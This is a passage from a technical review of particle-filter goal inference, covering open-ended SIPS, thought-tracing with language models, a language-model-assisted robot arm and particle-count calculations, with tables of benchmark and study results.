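| Enumeration | 0.309 | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | 0.354 | 0.153 or 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 5 | 0.336 | 0.163 or 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.16 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 10 | 0.342 | 0.183 or 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
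| Open-ended SIPS, N = 20 | 0.341 | 0.177 or 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 50 | 0.341 | 0.176 or 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Proposals alone, N = 50 | 0.318 | 0.137 or 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

With two particles, open-ended SIPS is about 90 times as fast as enumeration. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan (2024) cites its time of 0.08 seconds and reports that its accuracy matches exact inference. The accuracy matches on average over many runs, but an assistant watching one person gets only one run. With two particles, the true word's probability has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Using twenty particles reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07 and still takes less than half a second per action.

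Sampling is often more accurate than the exact calculation it approximates. One reason may be that enumeration spreads probability over hundreds of words, while the proposals concentrate on completions of towers, which were often right in these scenarios. This advantage should shrink as $N$ grows and the particles approach the exact posterior, but there is no sign of that by $N = 50$. Fifty particles may be too few, or the bias towards the favoured tower may prevent the method from ever reaching the exact answer.

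### Do people reason about the builder's plans?

The condition with irrational alternatives best tests whether people do more than complete towers. In one scenario, the true word was "stake", and at the tenth action the person put m on f. This move would be irrational for someone spelling "make" or "fake", because each word needs one of those letters. People, enumeration and open-ended SIPS all favoured "take" at that point. Only the proposals, used alone, failed to rank it above "make" and "fake".

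The next table shows similarity to people in each condition, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

| Condition | People with each other | Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | Enumeration | Proposals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34–0.35 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Garden paths | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Uncommon words | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30–0.32 |

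With irrational alternatives, people also gave the true word a higher average probability (0.18) than the proposals alone did (0.13 to 0.16). This is good evidence that people take the builder's plans into account.

The advantage of open-ended SIPS over the other methods depends on the measure. Its correlation is between 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.77 for enumeration. By total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the version with two particles is still closest to people, but the versions with five or more are slightly further from people than 50 proposals alone.

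Changing the prior raised the similarity more than switching from enumeration to open-ended SIPS did. With enumeration, the similarity was 0.19 when the prior used raw word frequencies and 0.31 when those frequencies were flattened. People evidently expect rarer words in a word game than in ordinary text. The researchers suggest deriving the prior and the proposals from people's guesses, which might close some of the remaining gap.

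Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the methods by subtracting a penalty for each word considered from the reward for guessing well. Enumeration scored lower than open-ended SIPS because it considers so many words. Proposals alone can score higher if checking a word against the builder's actions takes enough effort, since generating proposals without checking them takes a computer about 1/200 of the time of open-ended SIPS with two particles. From people's rewards in the condition with irrational alternatives, they infer that people find the checking worthwhile. The rewards do suggest that people check, but nobody measured how much effort it took them.

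### Why two particles fit people best

The version with two particles resembles people most, but in one set of runs it was the least accurate version of open-ended SIPS, and in the other it was as accurate as the rest. People were even less accurate, so a program that imitates them has to reproduce some of their errors.

The example with "pink" shows how a small $N$ does this. Before t moves, the exact probability of "pink" is 0.67, but the proposal suggests it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who draws a single word has nothing to compare it with, so over many such observers "pink" averages 0.80. With two draws, both are "pink" 64 per cent of the time and the observer is certain of it. The two words come up together 32 per cent of the time, and the weights then give "pink" one third. The average is

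$$0.64 \times 1 + 0.32 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.75.$$

With ten draws it is 0.68. The weights can only correct the proposal if the collection contains words to compare, so a small $N$ leaves the average observer between the obvious completion and the exact posterior. People's early guesses also favour words that complete the first few letters, while enumeration gives a much less certain answer.

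A small $N$ also reproduces the differences between people. One participant thinks of "jump" and another of "hump", just as two runs with two particles can contain different words. Setting $N = 2$ best matched the variance of people's guesses and also reproduced their trouble with "chump". Most participants didn't think of the word until the last step, and most runs with two particles didn't include it until then either, because the proposal rarely generated it. Enumeration, by contrast, gave it a noticeable probability two actions earlier.

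The evidence is too weak to conclude that people keep two words in mind. Two particles fit better than larger collections by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers chose the proposal and its settings to maximise similarity to these same participants. With a cruder proposal that completes any tower on the table, $N = 50$ fit best (0.32, against 0.29 for two particles).

### Longer on the garden path

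In one garden path, the true word was "mother", but the first moves suggested "tom", "atom" or "custom". By the eighth action, the proposals alone had shifted to words such as "other" and "her", because they depend mainly on the latest tower. People and open-ended SIPS with two particles still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom". Enumeration also ranked both words among its five most probable, so some of this persistence was reasonable.

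However, people stuck with their guesses longer than the model did, especially when the model had many particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that open-ended SIPS looks for new words after every action, and that a larger $N$ makes it more likely to find the right one. People may look for new words only when their current guesses, such as "atom", start to seem unlikely.

Research on reading supports the idea that a small collection makes garden paths worse. In a sentence such as "the horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing* (Levy, Reali and Griffiths, 2008) explains such failures with a particle filter whose particles are possible grammatical structures. Each round of resampling may delete the correct structure, so a longer ambiguous stretch makes failure more likely.

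Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, prove that on average a reader's surprise at the deciding word also grows with each round, even if the words in between carry no information. Surprise here means minus the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave the word. Resampling doesn't change that probability on average, but it makes it vary more, and the logarithm penalises very low values more than it rewards high ones. The increase per round is roughly

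$$\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{2N},$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the word's probability across the reader's possible structures, divided by its mean.

Suppose a reader gives the wrong structure a probability of 0.8, and the deciding word has a probability of 0.004 under that structure and 0.5 under the right one. With 25 particles, surprise rises by about 0.07 per round. If the reader had favoured the right structure by the same margin, surprise would rise by only 0.005 per round. With unlimited particles, it would not rise at all.

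The proof assumes that no new structures enter the collection. This assumption fits a person who stops thinking of new words, but not open-ended SIPS, which proposes words after every action. The comparison therefore supports the explanation that people look for new goals less often than the program does, though the evidence comes from sentences rather than goals.

The way participants entered their guesses may also have played a part. A word stayed on the list until the participant deleted it, so someone who had stopped believing in "atom" but didn't delete it would look stuck. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participant had only added words, and another 36 because they had never changed their guesses. Participants who deleted some words but left others would still be in the data.

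### What the proposals need

The quality of the proposals matters even when planning filters them, because filtering can't keep a word that the program never proposes. Filtering can still make up for many bad proposals. With the crude proposal that completes any tower, 50 particles gave the true word an average probability of 0.16, compared with 0.07 without filtering. The better proposal raised the filtered figure to 0.18.

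Spelling is a convenient case because word lists show which letters go together. For other tasks, the program would need to know which partial results tend to belong to the same goal, such as boiling water and adding tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting this knowledge from language models. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) point to another limit of open-ended SIPS, its reliance on actions alone. In their cooking task, a person says that they want a quick Italian dinner and then boils water. Boiling water fits rice as well as pasta, but the remark makes pasta the better guess.

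## Language models that supply the guesses: following a character's thoughts and helping a robot's operator

Open-ended SIPS relies on a table of which letters tend to go together. No comparable table exists for kitchens or conversations. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, can be used instead because that writing covers much of what people do with everyday things such as a sponge or an open fridge.

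Two recent systems use language models to generate their guesses. Thought-tracing follows what a character in a story believes and wants. Fu and colleagues' robot arm uses a language model to suggest what its operator might want to do next.

### Thought-tracing, step by step

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, modelled thought-tracing on sequential Monte Carlo. In one of their stories, David is searching a room for an object. He opens a cabinet, finds it empty, and opens the stove. The program handles such a story as follows:

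1. It splits the text into steps, separating sentences in which David acts or speaks from those that describe the situation.
2. A language model works out what David perceived at each step.
3. At the first step, the model writes four hypotheses about what David has in mind. Each gets a weight of one quarter.
4. At every later step, the model rewrites each hypothesis in the light of the story so far, including David's latest action.
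5. If David acted, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis. It picks one of six options, from "very likely" (around 90 per cent) to "very unlikely" (below 10 per cent). The program turns the ratings into numbers and normalises them.
6. If the effective sample size is below 2, the program resamples.
7. If the hypotheses are worded too similarly, the model paraphrases them.
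8. At the end, the model sums up the weighted hypotheses for each step and inserts the summaries into the story.

The program never receives the question about the story. A language model answers that question afterwards, using the story with the added thoughts.

Some of these steps do less than their counterparts in a particle filter. Kim and colleagues make the model always choose its most probable next word, so the propagation in step 4 involves no random draws, and two copies of a hypothesis will normally get the same successor. The model also writes the four starting hypotheses together, as a single list.

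Paraphrasing is also a weak form of rejuvenation, because it has no acceptance test and turns two copies of one belief into two wordings of that belief. The method paraphrases hypotheses when they share too much vocabulary, measured as the number of words in common divided by the number of distinct words across both, with a threshold of 0.25. "David believes the phone is in the cabinet" and "David believes the phone is in the stove" share six of eight distinct words, so they would count as too similar even though they describe different beliefs. A lost idea can still return, because the model rewrites every hypothesis at each step and may write the idea again.

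### Counting the same action twice

For hypothesis $h_t^i$ and action $a_t$, the usual weight in a particle filter is

$$w_t^i \;\propto\; w_{t-1}^i \; \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t^i)\; P(h_t^i \mid h_{t-1}^i)}{q(h_t^i \mid h_{t-1}^i, a_t)}.$$

Thought-tracing keeps only the term $P(a_t \mid h_t^i)$ from the importance weights. Kim and colleagues explain that computing the full weights would require the probabilities of the text the model generates, which most commercial services don't provide.

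The missing division by $q$ matters because the model is given the action before it writes the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone walking into a kitchen is equally likely to want milk or bread. They open the fridge first with probability 0.9 if they want milk and 0.3 if they want bread. If they do open it first, Bayes' rule puts the probability of milk at 75 per cent. Suppose also that the model samples its hypotheses with these correct probabilities, so 75 per cent of them are milk. Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.3 raises milk to 90 per cent, because this counts the open fridge twice, once when the model writes the hypotheses and again when they are weighted. The full weights, which include the prior and the division by $q$, are 0.9 × 0.5/0.75 for milk and 0.3 × 0.5/0.25 for bread. Both equal 0.6, so milk stays at 75 per cent.

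The answer would still be 90 per cent even with unlimited hypotheses, so the method doesn't converge to the exact posterior. The misleading actions on a garden path also count twice.

Without $P(h_t^i \mid h_{t-1}^i)$, a hypothesis is not penalized for including an implausible change of mind. If David walks past the object he seemed to want, the model can write that he has lost interest in it, and this hypothesis is judged on the same terms as one that explains his whole search.

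The printed formula also omits the old weight $w_{t-1}^i$, although the program could include it without any extra information. If the two ends of the rating scale are 0.9 and 0.1, a hypothesis that makes five actions in a row very likely should be 59,049 times as probable as one that makes them all very unlikely. Under the printed formula, it is only 9 times as probable, however long the story is.

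Resampling can preserve earlier evidence by copying the hypotheses it favored, but the program seldom resamples with these settings. It does so when one hypothesis is rated 0.9 and the other three 0.1, which gives an effective sample size of 1.7, but not when two are rated 0.9 and two 0.1, which gives 2.4. Without resampling, earlier actions can influence the result only through what the model writes.

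When Kim and colleagues gave all hypotheses equal weight throughout, accuracy fell by 0 to 9 percentage points across three language models and three sets of questions. Equal weights would have been correct if the written hypotheses already took full account of each action. The drop therefore suggests that the hypotheses don't fully account for the actions, and that the uncorrected weights partly compensate for this.

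Removing the step that works out what the character perceived caused larger losses, of up to 21 points. Letting the model correct its earlier hypotheses usually made the results worse. Kim and colleagues didn't compare using four hypotheses with using just one, so it is unclear how much keeping several helps.

### Better on beliefs than on goals

Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on four sets of questions about what people in a text believe, want or will do:

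- ParaphrasedToMi has 600 questions about short stories, many about false beliefs. Typically, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the character still expects to find it in the old place.
- BigToM has stories about a person's desires, beliefs and actions. After 510 people had checked a sample of 600, Kim and colleagues kept only the 249 on which more than 90 per cent of the checkers agreed.
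- FANToM has 64 conversations that people join and leave. The score is the share of conversations for which the model answers every question correctly.
- MMToM-QA has 200 questions about someone searching a home, roughly half about beliefs and half about goals. The researchers replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, because some objects were in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge.

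The table gives the percentage of correct answers without thought-tracing and with it.

| Model | ParaphrasedToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 → 76.0 | 11.1 → 41.5 | 74.5 → 78.4 | 39.8 → 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 9.4 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 42.9 → 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 → 74.3 | 1.9 → 30.2 | 70.6 → 75.5 | 28.6 → 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.3 → 74.3 | 0.0 → 1.9 | 51.0 → 60.8 | 32.7 → 29.6 |

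On BigToM, all four models already scored 94 per cent or more, which left little to gain.

With thought-tracing, nearly all the overall scores rose, but goal accuracy fell for all four models. Kim and colleagues write that the method improved every model on every benchmark, although Llama's overall score on MMToM-QA fell from 47 to 44. With about a hundred goal questions, a drop of two or three points in goal accuracy could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for Llama's drop of 15 points.

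The researchers' error analysis suggests a reason. When a character kept coming across an object without touching it, the models tended to guess that the character was looking for it. A planning model would lead to the opposite conclusion, since someone who wants an object and can see it has no reason to open another cupboard. Thought-tracing has no planner to check whether an action makes sense for a goal and relies only on the language model's rating.

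Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. On goal questions, adding thought-tracing to it raised Gemini's accuracy from 28.6 to 46.9 per cent and Qwen's from 32.7 to 40.8, but lowered Llama's from 44.9 to 35.7. The comparison for GPT-4o is unreliable because the paper gives its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting alone as 82.3 per cent on beliefs, 56.1 on goals and 56.0 overall, and the overall average can't be lower than both of its parts.

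The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that thought-tracing outperforms leading reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning, but this holds on ParaphrasedToMi and not on MMToM-QA. On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o with thought-tracing scored 76 per cent and OpenAI's o1 at most 73. On MMToM-QA, o1 reached 76.5 per cent and no model with thought-tracing scored above 69. Thought-tracing used much less text. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning matched o3-mini at its medium setting with less than half the output. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

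### How many goals to propose

Fu and colleagues' program for the robot arm also uses a language model to guess goals, but a physical action provides the evidence. From time to time, it gives the model a written description of the scene and a list of the goals already completed or rejected. The model returns a goal in a fixed form, an action and an object, such as "open" and "oven".

The program sends many such requests in parallel and then goes through the replies one at a time. It puts replies that mean the same thing in one group, even if the wording differs. After each reply it estimates the coverage, the probability that another reply would fall into an existing group:

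$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies so far and $f_1$ is the number of groups with only one reply. This is the Good-Turing estimator, which is based on the idea that goals seen only once are a sign of others not yet seen. The program stops when coverage reaches 0.95. With 40 replies and 2 goals seen once, coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. With 3 goals seen once, the program would need 60 replies.

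Fu and colleagues then drop the goals that appeared only once and turn each remaining group into a particle. Each particle's starting weight is its group's share of the remaining replies, so a goal that appears in 19 of 38 replies starts at 0.5. The number of particles varies with the scene, because a table full of objects gives many plausible goals, while an arm that has just opened the oven leaves only a few.

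The rule can stop the program too early. If the first two replies name the same goal, no goal has been seen only once, so the coverage is 1 and the program stops with a single goal. If the model suggests three goals with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two replies name the same goal 38 per cent of the time. A minimum number of replies would prevent this, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

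A coverage of 0.95 also refers only to what the model tends to suggest. If the operator wants something the model would never suggest in that scene, more replies won't reveal it.

### Reading the joystick

While the language model works in the background, the program updates the weights from the operator's steering. For each goal $\theta$, it computes the movement $a_R$ with which the robot would help, and compares its direction with that of the operator's command $a_H$:

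$$P(a_H \mid s, \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\big[\beta\,(\cos(a_H, a_R) + 1)\big].$$

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, however hard the operator pushes. With $\beta = 1$, a push straight towards the sponge and directly away from the cup favours the sponge by $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1.

The program updates the weights at every time step but averages the command over a full second, so each push is counted in many updates. At ten updates a second, one second of steering towards the sponge and at right angles to the cup would count as odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the sponge.

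Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-Blimp*, avoid this in a particle filter for a small airship that people direct by pushing it and calling out directions. The position readings from one push have a fixed total weight as evidence, so recording more of them doesn't make the push count for more. The filter chooses from a fixed list of goals without using a language model. Each particle pairs a goal with a path shape, so the filter can allow for someone pushing the airship sideways to get it round an obstacle. Across 300 trials, the filter identified the right goal within five interactions 86 per cent of the time when it used both pushes and voice commands.

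Fu and colleagues instead limit the damage by capping every goal's weight at 0.95, however strong the evidence. Suppose the sponge has reached the cap and the cup has the remaining 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, two updates in which the operator pushes towards the cup and away from the sponge raise the cup's weight to 0.74. If the odds were 22,000 to 1 in the sponge's favour, five such updates would only make the two equally likely.

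The cap discards any evidence beyond odds of 19 to 1, so the weights are no longer exact probabilities. It also protects the other goals only as a group. If the cup holds nearly all of the remaining 0.05, the weight of a third goal can still shrink to almost nothing, and that goal can then recover only at the next round of suggestions.

The robot helps only when a goal's weight is above 0.8. Even then, its movement makes up a tenth of the combined command and the operator's makes up the rest, and the operator alone opens and closes the gripper. A wrong guess therefore bends the arm's path only slightly. Help also stops quickly, because a single update that favours the cup over the sponge lowers the sponge's weight from the cap of 0.95 to 0.72, which is below the threshold.

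Relative weights can't show when every goal is wrong, so Fu and colleagues add a separate rule for that case. If the cosine is below 0 for every goal, the operator is steering more than 90 degrees away from all the suggested movements. The robot then stops helping, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next suggestions.

This rule works when all the suggested goals lie on one side. If two of them call for movements in opposite directions, every push is within 90 degrees of at least one, so the rule never applies. The operator then depends on the 0.8 threshold to prevent unwanted help.

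### Twelve people at the joystick

In the study by Fu and colleagues, 12 people from a university campus, six of whom had experience with robots, used a joystick to carry out household tasks with the arm on a table. They tried four ways of working, in varying order:

- direct control, without any help;
- SAPS, which blends the person's steering with a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements, and which the participants told their goal aloud;
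- CASPER, which infers the goal with a language model that also processes images, and then carries out the whole task by itself;
- the particle-based system.

A trial counted as a success if the participant finished within 90 seconds. In two of the three scenes, SAPS had additional training on ten demonstrations of each task, and CASPER and the particle-based system had a library of suitable skills. On these tasks, the particle-based system succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS or CASPER, and it identified the goal more accurately than CASPER.

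The third scene had new tasks for which the particle-based system had no skills, so participants first steered the arm through each task themselves. A language model then wrote code for a skill based on the recorded movement, and the operator's later corrections improved it. By the third attempt, all participants succeeded, compared with about 67 per cent of trials with SAPS. But participants repeated these tasks only with the particle-based system, so some of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

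Compared with direct control, the particle-based system reduced the time people spent steering but didn't noticeably raise the success rate or shorten the tasks. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to all the alternatives, and the other preferred direct control. Eight ranked SAPS last. Participants complained that SAPS resisted their steering and that CASPER kept interrupting because it had guessed the wrong goal.

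The preference is striking for such a small study, but it can't be credited to the particle filter alone. CASPER infers goals differently from the new system, and it also takes over the arm completely once it has guessed the goal. Participants might have liked CASPER better if it had left nine tenths of the control to them. The study also didn't include a version of the new system with a fixed list of goals, which would have shown how much the changing list adds. The researchers put markers on the objects so that errors in recognising them wouldn't affect the results.

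### How far these are particle filters

The next table compares both systems with a filter in the strict sense.

| | Strict particle filter | Thought-tracing | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a particle | Everything hidden, such as a goal and a partial plan | A few sentences about a character's thoughts | A goal |
| Source of new particles | Random draws from a known distribution | The language model's most probable text | Repeated replies from a language model, with duplicates merged |
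| Weight | Old weight times the corrected probability of the new observation | Rating of the latest action | Old weight times the fit with the steering, up to 0.95 |
| Correction for the proposal | Yes | No | Unnecessary under one assumption |
| Plans | Sampled, if the model includes them | Only if the text happens to mention one | One routine per goal |

The robot arm's method assumes that a goal's share of the language model's replies is a fair prior. Each goal has only one particle, so a goal that came up 19 times gets a larger prior but is not also counted 19 times. Within each round of suggestions, the update is plain enumeration, apart from the cap. Open-ended SIPS had to divide by the proposal probability because its prior was a separate table of word frequencies. The arm's method doesn't need this step because its only prior comes from the proposals.

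The start of a new round is less standard. New goals start with weights based on the replies, and Fu and colleagues describe no step that scores them on the operator's earlier steering. That steering affects the new round only through the arm's position and the record of completed and rejected goals. This keeps the program fast and lets a goal missing from one round enter the next with a substantial weight. But even if the operator has been steering steadily towards the sponge, the program may need new evidence of that goal after each new round starts.

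The arm's program represents plans only in a limited way. Its routine for opening the oven lines the gripper up with the door and then pulls, so a sideways movement can count as evidence for the oven. For a goal without a routine, the program assumes a straight line to the object. Either way, it expects only one movement per goal. An operator who approaches the oven from the other side will therefore seem to want something else, which is the problem that sampling plans was meant to solve.

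### Goals in conversation

An assistant can also use what a person says as evidence of their goals. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a shopping assistant that keeps a list of goals in plain words, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". For each goal, the program prompts a language model to play a person with that goal, then reads the probability the model assigns to what the customer said. This requires an open model, because the program needs access to those probabilities.

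The list always includes an "unspecified goal", for which the model simulates a person with no stated aim. A customer's request for something refreshing is more probable under the unspecified goal than under cocoa or noodles, so the program requests new suggestions. The "unknown" destination in Liao and colleagues' travel system worked similarly. The unspecified goal is a better test for a missing goal than the arm's 90-degree rule because it is compared with the other goals on the same evidence.

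In the shopping test and in a simulated household, human evaluators saw no significant improvement over a version that gave the planner the whole conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. This version has the model compare goals in pairs and ranks them by their share of wins. These shares are not posterior probabilities, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method converges.

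The later paper also includes a test on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was on the list, comparing pairs of answers found it every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely answer succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. When the model had to write the list itself, every method was right only about a third of the time, so on these questions better ranking did not make up for poor suggestions.

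### Lists, planners and programs

Two other systems avoid the problem by starting from a list of possible goals or skills and considering every item on it instead of sampling. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each possible goal and then compare the predictions with what the person did. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) updates the probability of each skill a teammate might be using and passes the result to a language model that plans.

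Systems from 2025 divide the work between language models and explicit calculation differently. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, take both the hypotheses and the likelihoods from a language model and use a conventional program only for the final step of Bayes' rule. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) keeps a planner, lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and starting belief, and scores each using the shortest path to the goal. Thought-tracing lacks this kind of check when a character ignores an object in plain view.

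*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest a few values for each hidden quantity, then sums over all of them. To save computation, the program begins with the latest step of the story and adds earlier steps only if the answer remains uncertain. If the latest action points clearly to the wrong goal, the program may stop before it reaches the earlier action that would have corrected the error.

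A language model can also write a pattern of behavior as a short computer program. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write many programs that might explain a person's movements on a grid, such as walking along a wall to a corner and then turning. They weight each program by how well it predicts the observed actions, and allow for random departures from it, much as Alanqary and colleagues allow for slips.

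Overall, this approach predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. The observers were much better when the person had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner, while the programs did best on repetitive routines. Jha and colleagues also compared weighting a fixed set of programs with a particle filter that replaces unlikely programs with new ones. Replacing programs improved early predictions when the starting set was small, but the benefit faded as the set grew.

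## How many particles the cases needed, and why

The systems described so far use from two to 2,000 particles. The table compares five cases that cover most of this range.

| Case | Possible goals | Particles | Particles per goal | New goals during a run | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS, accuracy tests (2020) | 3, 5 or 20 | 30, 50 or 200 | 10 | None (no rejuvenation) | How often the true goal ranks first, computing time |
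| SIPS, detours and failed plans (2020) | 3 | 90 | 30 | Rejuvenation | Probability of each gem on individual walks |
| Model with three kinds of mistake (2021) | 3 or 5 | 300 or 500 | 100 | Not stated | Correlation with people's judgments |
| Open-ended SIPS (2024) | 145 to 807 | 2 to 50 | 0.002 to 0.3 | New words after every action | Similarity to people, accuracy, computing time |
| Robot arm (2026) | No fixed list | Varies with the scene | 1 | Suggestions from a language model | Task success, steering time, preferences |

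The researchers chose these particle counts, and none is a measured minimum. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported ten particles per goal because that worked well when SIPS had the right model of the agent, but five might also have worked. The 2021 figure also understates the computation, because Alanqary and colleagues averaged ten runs for each estimate. Ten runs of 300 particles are not equivalent to one run of 3,000, though, because averaging gives every run equal weight, even one that lost the true goal, while a single large filter would give more weight to the particles that fit better.

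Only the 2024 study varied the number of particles. Adding particles mainly made the estimates vary less between runs, and all five standard deviations are within about 10% of $0.32/\sqrt{N}$. If that pattern continued, reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take about 1,000 particles, more than the number of words on the longest list.

Extra computation may also improve inference more when it goes to the planner than when it goes to more particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a second version of open-ended SIPS that used A* search and updated its cost estimates after every action instead of every two. With five particles, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.197 and took 0.67 seconds per action. The first version, with 50 particles, gave it 0.178 and took 0.95 seconds. But the five-particle version's results varied three times as much from run to run.

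Researchers in related work have also chosen the number of particles by trial and error. The program in *Language and Experience* (2025) learns the rules of a video game while playing it. It uses 20 particles because with 10 it sometimes failed to find good rules before the player died. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that infers a computer program from example inputs and outputs. The system's accuracy rose as the number of particles increased from 2 to 256, but the researchers used 64 to limit the computation per round.

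### Drawing the right goal

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many particles a filter needs. Suppose each draw produces the true goal with probability $q$. The chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-q)^n$, so a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

With 500 equally likely goals, $q$ is 1/500 and the program needs about 1,500 draws. Enumeration covers every goal with 500 evaluations, so sampling from a flat prior takes three times as many evaluations and can still miss the true goal. Merging duplicates would save little planning compared with enumeration, because the 1,500 draws contain about 475 different goals on average. The program would still do about 95 per cent of the planning that enumeration needs, and it would leave out about 25 goals at random.

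The 2020 accuracy tests used enough particles to include the true goal at the start. If a program randomly picks one of 20 goals for each of 200 particles, the chance of missing a particular goal is about 1 in 28,000. SIPS still nearly ruled out the true goal in about a fifth of the non-optimal Intrusion Detection sequences, so those failures must have another cause, such as too few plans that matched the person's actions.

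### Drawing a plan that fits

When particles contain plans, a successful particle must have both the true goal and a plan that fits the observations. If a draw has the true goal with probability $q$, and only a fraction $m$ of the plans drawn for that goal fit, each draw succeeds with probability $q \times m$, and the number of draws needed grows by a factor of $1/m$.

In the hypothetical corridor example from the section on the SIPS algorithm, about one in eighty of the blue particles followed the person to the second door and turned back when the person did. The table shows how well each of the three per-goal particle budgets would work for that walk, and what share of plans would have to fit for each budget to be reliable.

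| Particles per goal | Chance of at least one fit if 1 plan in 80 fits | Share of plans that must fit for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 26% |
| 30 | 31% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 72% | 3% |

Ten particles per goal are therefore enough when people mostly do what the model expects, but not when they make an unusual detour. To have a 95 per cent chance that at least one plan fits the person's moves in the corridor, the program would need 239 particles for the blue gem alone. With 500 equally likely goals and the same share of fitting plans, it would need about 120,000 particles in total.

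These figures assume the program draws each particle's whole history at once. Resampling along the way can reduce them considerably. Suppose a walk has three stretches, and one plan in five fits each stretch. Only one complete history in 125 fits, so the program would need 373 draws for the true goal. If it resamples after each stretch, it can restart every particle from a history that has fitted so far, and 19 particles are enough. This assumes all 19 particles have the true goal throughout, which is not the case on a garden path. Rejuvenation can help there, because each move is another chance to draw a fitting goal and plan.

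### The distance from proposal to posterior

The calculations so far treat every guess as either right or wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a more general result. Importance sampling is what a particle filter does in a single step without resampling. It draws guesses from a proposal $Q$ and weights each by the ratio of its posterior probability $\pi$ to its probability under $Q$. The number of draws needed is roughly $e^D$, where

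$$D = \sum_x \pi(x)\, \log \frac{\pi(x)}{Q(x)}$$

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the proposal. If the proposal is flat over 500 goals and the posterior has settled on one, $D$ is $\log 500$ and $e^D$ is 500.

The result gives the number of draws only up to a factor. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that $e^{D+t}$ draws are enough and $e^{D-t}$ are too few when $t$ is large compared with the typical variation in the logarithm of the ratio. For example, a 95 per cent chance of drawing a particular goal out of 500 takes three times $e^D$ draws.

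The number of particles needed depends on how much the proposal differs from the posterior, and not directly on the number of possibilities. One of their examples uses paths across a 100 by 100 grid that only go up or right, of which there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$. A program meant to sample these paths uniformly can propose a path by choosing up or right with equal probability until it reaches an edge. This proposal is close enough to the target that $e^D$ is only about 4.

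Small errors at every step, on the other hand, add up. Suppose a person passes 100 junctions, and the proposal goes left half the time when it should go left 70 per cent of the time. Each junction adds only 0.082 to $D$, but the total is 8.2, so $e^D$ is about 3,700. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that for repeated two-way choices like these, the traditional approach of choosing the sample size from the variance of the estimate can give a far larger sample than necessary. Their formula for that approach gives about 2.8 million draws for the 100 junctions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the effective sample size with the chi-squared divergence, which determines the variance of the estimate.

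### Why the two requirements multiply

When a particle contains a goal $g$ and a plan $p$, the divergence splits into two parts. The posterior probability of the pair is $\pi(g)\,\pi(p \mid g)$ and its probability under the proposal is $Q(g)\,Q(p \mid g)$. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum, and averaging it over the posterior gives

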